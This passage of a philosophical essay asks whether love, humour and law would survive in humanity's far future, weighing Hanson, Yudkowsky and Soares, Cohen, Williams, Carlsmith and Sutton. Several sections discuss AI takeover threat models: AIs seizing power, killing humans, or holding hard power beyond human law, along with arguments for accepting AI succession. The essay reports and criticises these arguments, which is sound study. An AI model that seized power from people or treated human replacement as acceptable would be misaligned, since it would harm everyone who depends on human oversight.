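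Features that people keep by choice could be lost if their choices changed. Beings who could edit their own minds could have the pleasure of a joke without the joke, or stop wanting either. Hanson's worry about drift would also apply more strongly, because there would be no competition to correct the drift. Exact copying could preserve a feature, but Bostrom thought that a society that banned all experiment in order to stay the same would be undesirable. If later beings remained free to change, each generation would have to decide again whether to keep love and humour.

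## How similar must the future version be?

If later beings keep love and humour, they will keep changed versions, and people alive now may find little in those versions to care about. Hanson's forecast is more likely to be right if it allows for more change, but it then gives less reason to expect that what people value today will survive.

### One song, or something like music

Hanson raised this problem himself when he talked to Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, he began with someone who likes a particular song. That person might accept losing the song as long as people still liked hip hop, and losing hip hop as long as they still liked music. They might even accept losing music if people enjoyed something similar that was complex, difficult and impressive, with room for skill and expression. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop, and this bothered him.

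Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value. She had earlier given the example of broccoli, which she enjoys. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy a different food instead, but she would mind no longer having food she liked. Hanson objected that people can't easily tell what they value at this level. An observer can infer someone's values from their choices, but the inferences are precise only for options similar to those the person has chosen, and nobody has had to choose between hip hop and whatever might replace music in a million years.

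Hanson is right that the stopping point is unclear, but that doesn't make every stopping point acceptable. A single grain of sand is clearly not a heap, even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one.

The invented figures below show how much depends on the way value falls as similarity decreases. Ruth and Omar agree about what will probably happen to music, and each gives a score of 100 to a future that still has their favourite song.

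| Closest thing to survive | Chance | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The song itself | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Hip hop, without that song | 4% | 90 | 40 |
| Music, without hip hop | 25% | 80 | 10 |
| Something like music that people enjoy | 30% | 60 | 2 |
| Something that does the work of music but that nobody enjoys | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| None of these | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each outcome's chance by its worth and adding the results gives about 46 for Ruth and 6 for Omar. Both think there is a 90% chance that some version of music will survive, but Omar expects to lose nearly everything he cares about in music. Better forecasts might not bring their totals closer. If they learned for certain that the closest survivor would be something like music that people enjoy, Ruth's total would rise to 60 and Omar's would fall to 2.

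The last step of Hanson's ladder is something people enjoy. The table also includes a version nobody enjoys, because the functional argument applies to it too. If music exists because it keeps work crews in time and helps people remember stories, a silent timing signal and a good filing system would meet the same needs.

### Whether one loss can ruin everything

Omar's scores fall gradually, if steeply. In *Value is Fragile*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile* dates to 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a future could lose nearly all its worth by lacking one component of human value. His argument has four premises:

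1. Human value has many components, including enjoyment, novelty, and contact with real people and events.
2. Some components are critical. A future that lacked one of these would have almost no worth, even if it kept all the others.
3. Minds don't acquire these components just by becoming more intelligent. Humans got them from a particular evolutionary history.
4. If no powerful mind wants a missing component, nothing will bring it back.

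He concluded that a future whose goals do not come from human ones in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

His main example is boredom. He imagined a mind with almost all human values but no wish to avoid doing the same thing over and over. It might find one extremely good experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that constantly felt it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.

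Yudkowsky would accept a future that didn't look human. He said he would welcome strange beings who traded unimaginable goods and pursued pleasures he couldn't share. On Hanson's ladder, he would allow much abstraction as long as certain components survived.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than the claim that some differences matter. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten components. A future that scores 1 on nine components and 0 on the tenth is worth 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's second premise is that the critical components combine more like a product. Hanson could easily accept the weaker claim, since an average also falls when a component is missing.

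The case for the product rests largely on how people react to examples like the endless replay, and reactions differ. One reader of the essay said he didn't share the reaction to this example. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might consider the replay close to ideal. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe galaxies full of tiny brains that feel maximum pleasure forever. They call this a likely tragedy compared with the more diverse and happy future that could have existed. This claim is more cautious than the 2009 one, because a future can be much worse than the best alternative and still be worth a lot.

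Hanson commented on *Value is Fragile* that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. That explains the apparent luck, but beings with quite different values would find their own history just as fortunate.

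Hanson has also disputed how likely such a loss is. He told Aaronson that people who fear AI assume values will change at random until nobody today would value them. He said that to single out AI, they must also believe that without AI, some human core would keep our descendants within bounds. Aaronson questioned the idea of random change because he didn't know how anyone would measure the space of possible values. He thought the important question was what values the AIs people are likely to build would have.

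In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He paraphrased one of its core arguments as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other settings from the fact that natural selection or training on data produced it. The same reasoning seems to apply to human descendants, though AI could bring great change sooner and leave less time to correct it.

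Another reader of *Value is Fragile* defended boredom on functional grounds. Animals that suffer from boredom, such as parrots and dogs, tend to have large brains and long lives, and have to cope with varied surroundings. Spiders and sea urchins seem not to mind monotony. He argued that minds competing in a changing world have to keep learning, so they will keep boredom too. He thought Yudkowsky's argument applied fully only to an AI with no competitors.

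### Calculation in place of a feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement. They agree that any capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand. Humans do this partly because curiosity feels good, but another mind could instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much the information would improve its decisions on average.

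Suppose such a mind notices an odd patch of soil, and digging it up takes 1 unit of effort. If one such patch in 200 hides something worth 500 units, digging yields 2.5 units on average, a net gain of 1.5, so the mind digs. If it later learns that only one patch in 1,000 hides anything, digging yields 0.5 on average, so it leaves the next patch alone. It doesn't need to enjoy finding things out to make these choices, or to learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating for reasons that aren't obvious at the time.

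A similar calculation can replace boredom as a reason to try new things. Yudkowsky and Soares give the deliberately silly example of a mind that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, and the tastier the better. With a billion galaxies to use, it spends its first million years and the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements become tiny, it makes the best recipe in all the remaining galaxies until the end of time. This mind explores as much as it needs to, but its future is still close to the endless replay that Yudkowsky described in 2009.

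If rivals kept inventing things, the cheesecake eater would have to go on exploring to keep up. So the reader who defended boredom is probably right that competition would preserve the search for new things. But competition is a much weaker reason to expect that any of the searchers would dislike repetition.

A mind without curiosity would have little reason to add it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding it to taking a drug that made you delighted whenever you opened a car door. Opening the door is useful for getting into the car, but the delight wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might waste time opening and closing the door. They add that a mind that already had a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

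*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier essay, separates three things that people call curiosity: a set of useful behaviours, a drive that evolved to produce them, and a pleasure that people value for its own sake. A capable mind will need the behaviours but won't necessarily have the pleasure. The functional argument for love and laughter is limited in the same way, because it concerns what they do.

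A commenter on that essay replied that powerful minds would probably have curiosity drives by default. A finished superintelligence could work out the value of information, but a mind still in training can't yet do that well, and a drive to explore would help it learn. A 2017 experiment gives this some support. Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a software agent for reaching situations it had failed to predict, and it made progress in *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. A year later, Yuri Burda and colleagues found that a television showing unpredictable images distracted a similar agent from finding its way through a simulated maze, which illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a simple drive can be inefficient. Neither experiment shows that the agents felt anything.

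Another commenter described how a group of robots could explore many possibilities without any of them being curious. Each robot would commit completely to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and they don't claim that every AI will replace feelings with calculation. They also allow that an AI might have some distant analogue of humour, but they expect it to lack the human kind, because humour seems to have evolved for very specific reasons.

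### Two beings that behave alike

Many people could accept a future without human curiosity more easily than one in which nobody feels anything. A 2016 Econlib essay raised the second possibility as an objection to *The Age of Em*. It argued that if AIs simulated thoughts and feelings perfectly but had neither, talk of their welfare would be nonsense, and that preferring a world with trillions of them and no humans to the present world might be the greatest moral error ever made.

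Grace compares a person enjoying something with a process that only raises a number. This comparison requires two assumptions: that worth depends on experience, and that two beings can behave alike when only one of them has experience. The second assumption is weaker than the claim that philosophical zombies are possible. A zombie, as Read the Sequences explains, would match a conscious person atom for atom but have no experience. Grace's two beings could be quite different inside, just as a singer and a loudspeaker can produce the same note, so someone who thinks zombies are impossible can still agree with her.

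Yudkowsky and Soares side with Grace in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, also in the supplement. They point out that a sneeze is separate from the feeling of sneezing. In principle, a body without a brain could make the same motion if someone sent the right signals to its muscles. They think the same is true of thoughts, and give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion without needing to be conscious. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it's weak evidence that a machine could match people at everything, including conversation about feelings, without having any. Their best guess is that most AIs smarter than humans would not be conscious, though they admit they might be wrong.

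Hanson gave Grace two replies. He first argued that customers who cared about experience would want AIs that at least seemed to have it, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious would be to make it conscious. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a conscious assistant, driver or cook. Grace thought they might prefer one that felt nothing. Hanson's argument assumes that real experience is the cheapest way to produce the appearance of it. But he also says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, so customers could judge only by appearance. A maker who found a cheaper way to produce the same appearance, as the café did when it replaced its pianist with a loudspeaker, would win their business.

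His second reply was that either things with complex behaviour have experience or they don't. Since people have it, anything with equally complex behaviour would have it too, and Grace's two beings could not differ in this respect. The conclusion follows only if experience depends on behaviour alone. The case for conscious ems needs only the weaker assumption that a brain's organisation is enough for consciousness in any material, since an em would copy that organisation as well as the behaviour.

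Nobody knows which of these assumptions are true. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote that experts do not know whether AI systems will be as richly conscious as ordinary humans within five to thirty years. Talking to the systems won't settle the question, because they learned to describe feelings from human writing.

Even if some later minds are conscious, consciousness might not last. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main reason to expect any particular feature in the distant future is that something there wants it. A conscious AI that didn't value consciousness might redesign itself without it. When pressed for a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, though they find such an AI more plausible than one with a sense of humour.

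### Laughter, love and law

If the signal is all that matters, robots that made short, breathy sounds whenever they started a mock fight would be laughing, even if they felt nothing. Someone who prizes amusement would see no value in this laughter, and would much prefer a being that was silently amused. But laughter without amusement can still involve feeling. Friends often laugh when they meet, although nobody has made a joke, because they are glad to see each other. If future beings laughed only in that way, they would have lost comedy but kept a pleasure in each other's company that many people value more.

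Love without exclusivity is a smaller departure, since parents already love several children and some human couples already have other partners. Someone could give two partners the guarantee against leaving that Frank described, and keep it. Among humans, a second partner takes time away from the first, but an em could run a copy of itself for each. This version would lack something important for people who feel that being chosen over everyone else is part of what makes love worth having. It would still meet the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set in *Losing the Future*. They want a future of people who care about one another and live full, varied lives, and they don't much mind whether our descendants have two eyes or five. Partners who behaved devotedly but felt nothing would not meet that standard, even if they were exclusive.

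A legal system with no human subjects could resemble ours very closely. AIs might have courts, contracts and published judgments, and keep the peace for a million years, which would completely fulfil Hanson's forecast about law. But people value law mostly for what it does for those it protects. If the AIs felt nothing, their courts would be worth little or nothing, whereas if they could suffer, the same courts might prevent a great deal of misery. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that conscious AIs would deserve rights.

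The reason the system had no human subjects would also matter. Humans might have chosen to live elsewhere under their own laws, or the AIs might have killed them. The courts could be identical in both cases, so nobody could judge whether the outcome was good by looking only at the surviving institution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if AIs killed everyone but went on to care for each other and make art, this would still be an atrocity, though less tragic than a lifeless universe.

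## The case for preserving the human form

Someone could want human love and laughter to continue even if later beings are conscious, funny and fond of each other, and have lives at least as good as ours. The owner of an old house may similarly refuse to swap it for an equally good new one. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky feared a future worth almost nothing, but the concern for preserving human love and laughter applies even if the replacement is excellent.

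### Valuing a statue and valuing its beauty

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when something more valuable could take its place. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes his example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. If only the amount of beauty in the world matters, this person has done well. Cohen thought the person had mistreated the statue by regarding it as a mere container for beauty.

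Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it carries. A thing has what he called particular value when people value it as the very thing it is, as they might value a statue. It has personal value when someone values it because of its relation to them. For example, Cohen had used the same pencil eraser since he first became a lecturer, and he would have hated to lose it, even though it was worn and he could easily have bought another.

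Love and humour can have both personal and particular value. A couple wouldn't trade their oldest private joke for a better one, even if it is feeble. The joke has personal value for them, but that gives strangers little reason to preserve it. The case for keeping human love into the far future has to rest on particular value, because everyone now personally attached to it will be long dead.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, writes the bias as a threshold. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the size of the bias, we should replace it only when

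*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose human love is worth 10 and the bias is 3. Then a new kind of love worth 12 should not replace it, but one worth 14 should. Cohen did not say how large the bias should be. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) partly disagreed with Cohen's refusal to say how far people should act on it. The size matters a great deal here because, in a million years, beings might find improvements that far exceed any modest threshold.

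Bader pointed out that the bias also protects the results of mistakes. If someone wrongly replaces the love worth 10 with the one worth 12, the bias then favours the new kind, and the kind worth 14 is no longer good enough to replace it. So if our successors had already lost human love, by Cohen's principle they should keep whatever they had instead.

Nebel thinks Cohen's principle gives the wrong answer when people could restore an original. His example is the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which probably dealt with comedy. If a later writer's fake had replaced it, and we could recover the original by destroying the fake, he thinks we would have reason to do so. Cohen's principle favours the fake because it exists. Nebel also notes that nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last forever. Many jokes are similar, since part of their charm is that they suit one moment and then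 pass.

### From single things to kinds and practices

No joke or marriage that exists now will last into the far future, so Cohen's argument helps the case for preserving the human form only if it extends to kinds and practices. Nebel gives some support for extending it. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, he thinks they could reasonably regret the loss, even if they felt better overall. They would be attached to a kind of experience rather than a particular instance of it.

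A practice can also be a particular thing with a history. Carpenters have rebuilt the Ise Shrine in Japan about every twenty years for some 1,300 years, apart from a long break during civil wars. Visitors value the continuing practice, so they do not complain that the timber is new. Human comedy might similarly continue through any number of new jokes and comedians.

On this reading, Cohen would not be satisfied if humour merely arose again. If a later species invented jokes without having heard ours, its comedy would be a replacement, however similar. Comedy that successors learned from humans could count as the same practice, even if they changed it a lot. So people who accept Cohen's argument should care more about whether successors inherit humour from humans than about whether it is useful enough to arise again.

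They would still have to say how much change a practice can survive. Nebel imagines All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, admitting undergraduates, hosting children's parties and becoming a Christian rock label. It might keep its name and buildings, but hardly anyone would say that Cohen's college had survived. Similarly, a chain of teachers and pupils could connect human comedy to something just as different from it.

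The philosopher Samuel Scheffler instead bases the bias on the nature of valuing. People become attached to what they know, and can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) develops this idea, arguing that a moderate tendency to keep things is worth having because breaking an attachment is painful, and someone who always looks for improvements may be less happy than someone content with what they have. Quigley's account also explains why people want to restore what they have recently lost, and why that wish fades.

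Quigley's argument is easier to defend than a claim about value itself, but it justifies preserving much less. If human laughter died out so slowly that each generation was attached only to its own way of laughing, nobody would be pained by losing it, so the argument supports gradual change at least as well as preservation.

### Loyalty to one's own species

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, gave a different reason for favouring humans, namely that they are our own kind. He was answering the philosopher Peter Singer, who calls such favouritism speciesism and compares it to racism. Singer thinks the wrongness of killing a creature depends on its own characteristics, such as self-awareness, not its species. Williams replied that hearing that human beings are trapped in a burning building is enough to make us send help.

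Williams thought that humans matter more to us than other beings do, but that nothing matters to the universe. He thought that people who want some higher authority to approve of our preferences still half believe in one. He also thought that favouring humans differs in structure from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. Someone who rescues a stranger because the stranger is human usually isn't relying on any such claim.

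Williams's test case was the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to remove some of ours painlessly. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and he thought the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species without having to show that humans were better. The aliens might even conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans, and the collaborators' principles might then oblige them to agree. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

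Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treachery. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against this kind of objection and against several from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argued that speciesism is more like racism than Williams allowed, that species membership is arbitrary, and that Williams relied on a disputed theory in which people's reasons depend on what they already care about. In the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, Ned Hettinger adds that humans can side with other creatures without taking the universe's point of view. He thinks the question is which group loyalties are acceptable, and that calling humanism a loyalty does not answer it.

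Williams shows that loyalty to one's species makes sense, but not how much it permits. It may well justify resisting one's own replacement, but it would not justify cruelty to other minds. Williams acknowledged the lies and violence that group loyalties often bring. AIs could also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, and it is unclear whether loyalty to humans would extend to ems.

### Activities that need a future

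Scheffler's best-known argument concerns what people alive now need from the future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He also considered the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody can have children and everyone alive dies naturally. Nobody dies early in that world, yet Scheffler guessed that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. Few would start looking for a cancer cure that might take a century to find, and writing a history or improving a law might also seem pointless.

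People know that they and everyone they love will die, and they mostly carry on. Scheffler concluded that in some respects the survival of people not yet born matters more to us than our own.

This is a conjecture about how people would react, and critics doubted parts of it. Harry Frankfurt thought that music and friendship would keep their value because people enjoy them for their own sake. Susan Wolf suggested that people facing the end might still find good reason to care for each other. Mark Johnston compared the argument to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's activities depend on a later generation for their value, and there must eventually be a last generation, then no generation's activities seem to have value.

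Johnston's objection counts against the strongest version of Scheffler's argument, in which the future supplies all the value, but not against a weaker version in which some projects need successors. Those successors might not have to be human. An AI could continue a mathematician's work, though it would have no use for a cure for cancer. A novelist who writes about jealousy needs readers who can understand jealousy, whether or not they are human. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to want successors who share some human concerns, and more reason to want human successors when the work is for human bodies.

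### Goods that depend on human limits

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends human limits more directly. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he opposed radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond the human range. He argued that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for another. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he added that people appreciate achievements partly by imagining themselves doing them. A spectator who has run for a bus has some idea of what a marathon runner is going through. People don't admire a car for covering the same distance much faster.

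Humour fits this view because, if *Inside Jokes* is right, a mind that noticed all its assumptions might stop making errors but also stop enjoying jokes. Human love may also be meaningful partly because a person has only one life to share.

The main objection to Agar's argument is that more capable minds could have goods of their own. An ape who reasoned as Agar does would have refused to become human, and would have missed music and science. Agar can answer that the ape would have been right by its own standards, since his view makes such values relative to a species. But then our successors could also be right to prefer their own goods. Agar therefore gives humans a reason not to transform themselves, but does not give anyone else a reason to regret it if they do.

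### Loyalties that pay and loyalties that do not

Hanson accepts that some partiality is unavoidable. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Mowshowitz that genetic or cultural evolution can't work unless each population promotes things like itself. But he distinguished what he called fertile factions from infertile ones. A faction is fertile if promoting it carries your genes or culture forward. He gave family, region and race as examples of fertile factions. His theory predicts that people will favour such groups, and he thinks this may be some reason to accept the preference.

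Hanson offered two examples of infertile factions. Someone who promotes their own generation at the expense of later ones leaves less behind. And people on Earth could "win" against space settlers today by preventing anyone from leaving, since settlers might otherwise grow rich and reduce Earth to a small minority. But all human genes are on Earth now, so keeping everyone here would stop the whole lineage from growing without increasing the share of one's own genes. Hanson expects creatures who are loyal to their lineage to outcompete those who are loyal to their present form.

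He thinks favouring biological humans over artificial minds is like favouring Earth over space. The range of possible minds is larger than the human range, and our descendants could spread into it. If we treat artificial minds as our descendants, they can help our lineage grow. He expects them to go on taking sides in our old arguments, such as Plato against Aristotle, so everything else we care about could spread with them. Grace objected that this doesn't fit his other predictions. If minds change beyond recognition as they spread, they may no longer care about either side, and we would have gained resources for beings we saw no value in.

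Mowshowitz pointed out that AIs will never have our genes, which is a serious difficulty for the genetic half of the argument. Natural selection does not favour a warbler for raising a cuckoo chick, however well the chick thrives. Hanson answered that AIs could carry our culture, including choices such as democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to ensure that. So whether AIs belong to a fertile faction depends on how much they would inherit from us, which is the point in dispute.

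Aaronson rejected the test itself, saying that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can show him which kinds of partiality he should have. Hanson suggested that evolutionary success could be a moral reason, but his own examples count against this. Race is on his list of fertile factions, and he told Aaronson that society has strong norms against favouring one's race even though evolution could select for it. If those norms are right, a loyalty can spread one's genes and still be wrong. A loyalty that doesn't spread one's genes, such as care for a friend's orphaned child, can be admirable.

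Aaronson also separated the wish that one's group should dominate from the wish that it should continue to exist. He expected many more people, including moral philosophers, to accept the second. Hanson argues mostly against the first. Someone who lets settlers leave Earth can still object if the settlers come back and kill everyone who stayed.

Mowshowitz defended partiality as a rule of thumb. He agreed with Hanson that he values being human partly because it goes along with other things he cares about. He liked the idea of humans in space but thought people could reasonably worry about settlers who gave up music and art, grew powerful and returned to rule. When Hanson compared AIs to grandchildren who spend their inheritance as they please, Mowshowitz said there was a broad range between being sad about a grandchild's choices and wishing the grandchild had never been born. A rule of thumb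 should give way to better evidence, so if people could reliably learn what a particular AI valued, it would matter much less that the AI was not human.

### Fear of the other

Hanson has also accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an outsider because it is different. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, reconstructed the charge in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*:

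1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal or seize power, and more likely to have values that lead to a worthless future.
2. AIs are not more likely to do or have any of these.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism.

Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on the second step and that Hanson has not supported it well enough. Training AIs to fit into the economy doesn't show that they will have values like ours. Like Aaronson, he doubts that laws would protect people from AIs that held most of the hard power. He also denies that the usual critics are prejudiced against silicon, since people such as Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about the welfare of an AI that can be happy or suffer.

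Not all fear of difference is a vice. Parents are right to keep their children away from a neighbour who likes to murder people. Carlsmith notes that every ethical view draws lines, because we need to explain why people may own a laptop but not a slave. He adds that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones, so such fear deserves suspicion even when it turns out to be right.

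Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that human values would drift very far even without AI. This drift might lead our human descendants to values that we would find horrifying even after full reflection. Hanson takes this as a reason to relax about AI, but Carlsmith observes that someone who cares about the future could equally conclude that people should exert more control over both AI and the drift in human values. He gives little weight to whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values, and asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If reasoning could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have failed by his own standards by preventing its abolition.

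But Hanson denies that reasoning causes much of the change in values, so he can't rely on this comforting version of history. Carlsmith still shares his unease about controlling what later people will value, and thinks that people who want to align AI should feel it too.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed part of Hanson's point. Clever people don't unite against everyone else, because they have little in common apart from being clever. AIs might be similarly divided, with humans and AIs on both sides of most conflicts. Another reader replied that this helps only if many of the AIs are reliably on good terms with humans. Otherwise, humans might fare just as badly among rival AIs as under a single one.

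### Three ways to keep it

People who want to preserve the human form could protect a human community, pass on chosen legacies, or fix certain values throughout the world.

| Method | What it could keep | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected community | Living people and their ways of life | Stronger neighbours who leave it alone | Little influence elsewhere |
| Chosen legacies | Some laws, texts, habits and minds | Successors who go on using them | Much effort that leaves no trace |
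| Values fixed worldwide | The chosen values everywhere | A power that no rival can escape | Stagnation and lasting mistakes |

A protected community demands the least from everyone else. The roughly 400,000 Amish of North America keep many old customs while trading with their neighbours, but they rely on their neighbours' law. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and they could hardly have resisted a different ruling.

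In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson predicted something similar for humans in the age of em. Human retirees would keep most of the planet outside the em cities. Ems could easily buy that land, but he thought they wouldn't care enough to do so. He expected the em economy to double every month or faster. If human investments doubled only every two months, they would grow 64-fold in a year while the economy grew 4,096-fold. The humans would be far richer than before, but their share of the economy would fall to one sixty-fourth of what it had been.

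Instability among ems may threaten humans more than poverty does. Hanson supposed that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so a promise to protect someone for 80 years would have to hold through 80,000 years of em experience. He considered wars and revolutions among ems the main long-run risk to humans. He hoped that retired ems, who would run more slowly and face the same risk, would help humans promote stability.

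Legacies could reach further, but Hanson doubts that most attempts would last. He compares them to standing in a river and trying to affect a friend many miles downstream. Splashing makes no difference that far away, and even a dam has little effect once it fills and overflows. Similarly, if someone opens an extra sandwich shop, another may soon close, leaving as many as before. Money can have more influence when investments grow faster than the economy. A fund that grows at 5% a year in an economy growing at 3% would increase its share almost sevenfold in a century, but only if its trustees kept to the plan.

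Shared standards, such as languages, last better, but Hanson notes that few people get the chance to shape them. He observes that by far the most common way for living things to influence the distant future has been to have children who have children. The more common a kind of creature is, the more everything else adapts to it.

This helps the preservers more than Hanson's remarks on partiality suggest. If he is right, they should want human-like minds to be numerous before other kinds take over the economy. Hanson argues that an age of em would give people today a larger legacy than a direct move to other kinds of AI, because ems would fit into existing jobs and institutions, and later machines would then have to fit in with the ems.

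### The price of control

Fixing values worldwide would avoid dependence on neighbours or luck. In his 2016 essay, Hanson accepts that people who dislike where competition leads could promote strong regulation, which might have to be global if the gains from breaking it were large. Bostrom likewise thought that only a coordinated world could control its own evolution.

But Hanson fears that people in such a world would choose not to expand. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that civilisation could fill the nearest million galaxies or remain in the solar system and slowly decay. A government that wanted to keep humanity's descendants from changing would have to stop them leaving, because nobody could control them once they had settled another star. Hanson prefers expansion even though he expects the settlers' values to be very different from ours. He also told Mowshowitz that minds whose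 values could never change would be greatly impoverished.

Grace suggested merely delaying change to gain more control over it. Hanson doubted this would matter in the long run. He imagined people in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers could be like, or thinking for twenty years before building any. They would have learned little, he said, because people learn about many things only by doing them.

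Most mistakes with computers, however, could be corrected. Lantz thought critics of AI fear catastrophe, not drift. He compared some outcomes to black holes, which a civilisation can enter but not leave, and noted that Hanson himself fears one such outcome, a permanent ban on space travel.

Delaying a permanent change can be worthwhile if people would learn from the delay whether the change is good. To take invented figures, suppose the change has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 20. Making it now is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2 on average. If waiting loses 1 but reveals which outcome to expect, people could go ahead only in the good case, and would expect (0.6 × 10) − 1 = 5. If waiting taught them nothing, they would lose 1 for no benefit. If the change were easy to reverse, they could try it without waiting.

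The case for delay is strongest for changes that nobody could undo and that people could safely learn about beforehand. Human extinction is an obvious example, at least where small trials could reveal the danger. The departure of the first interstellar settlers may be another. But a world government strong enough to enforce the delay might also be impossible to remove, so a temporary pause that any of several powers could end is less dangerous than a permanent authority.

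### Whether AIs would be acceptable heirs

In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He suggested that people can choose whether to see these successors as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear, and he encouraged pride. He called the transition from reproducing life to designed minds one of the great stages of the universe.

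The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued against such a succession the same year in *Keep the Future Human*. He proposed that developers not combine high intelligence, broad ability and independence in one system, because a system with all three would tend to replace people. Systems with only one or two could remain tools. He wanted governments to enforce the restriction partly by limiting computing power.

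In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, who had warned of gradual disempowerment, offered an explanation for views like Sutton's. People who work on AI may find it painful to think they are helping to cause a disaster. The belief that being replaced by AI is noble or inevitable would relieve that discomfort, so it is likely to spread whether or not it is true. This is a good reason for believers to check their arguments, but it doesn't refute them. Opponents could also take comfort in believing that humans are too special to replace.

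Sutton's four reasons are about what will happen. Even if they are all correct, they don't show that the successors would deserve to inherit anything. Parents can be proud of a child who surpasses them, but hardly of one who murders the rest of the family. His first reason is also awkward for anyone who welcomes the succession, because if nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can prevent the handover or consent to it on humanity's behalf.
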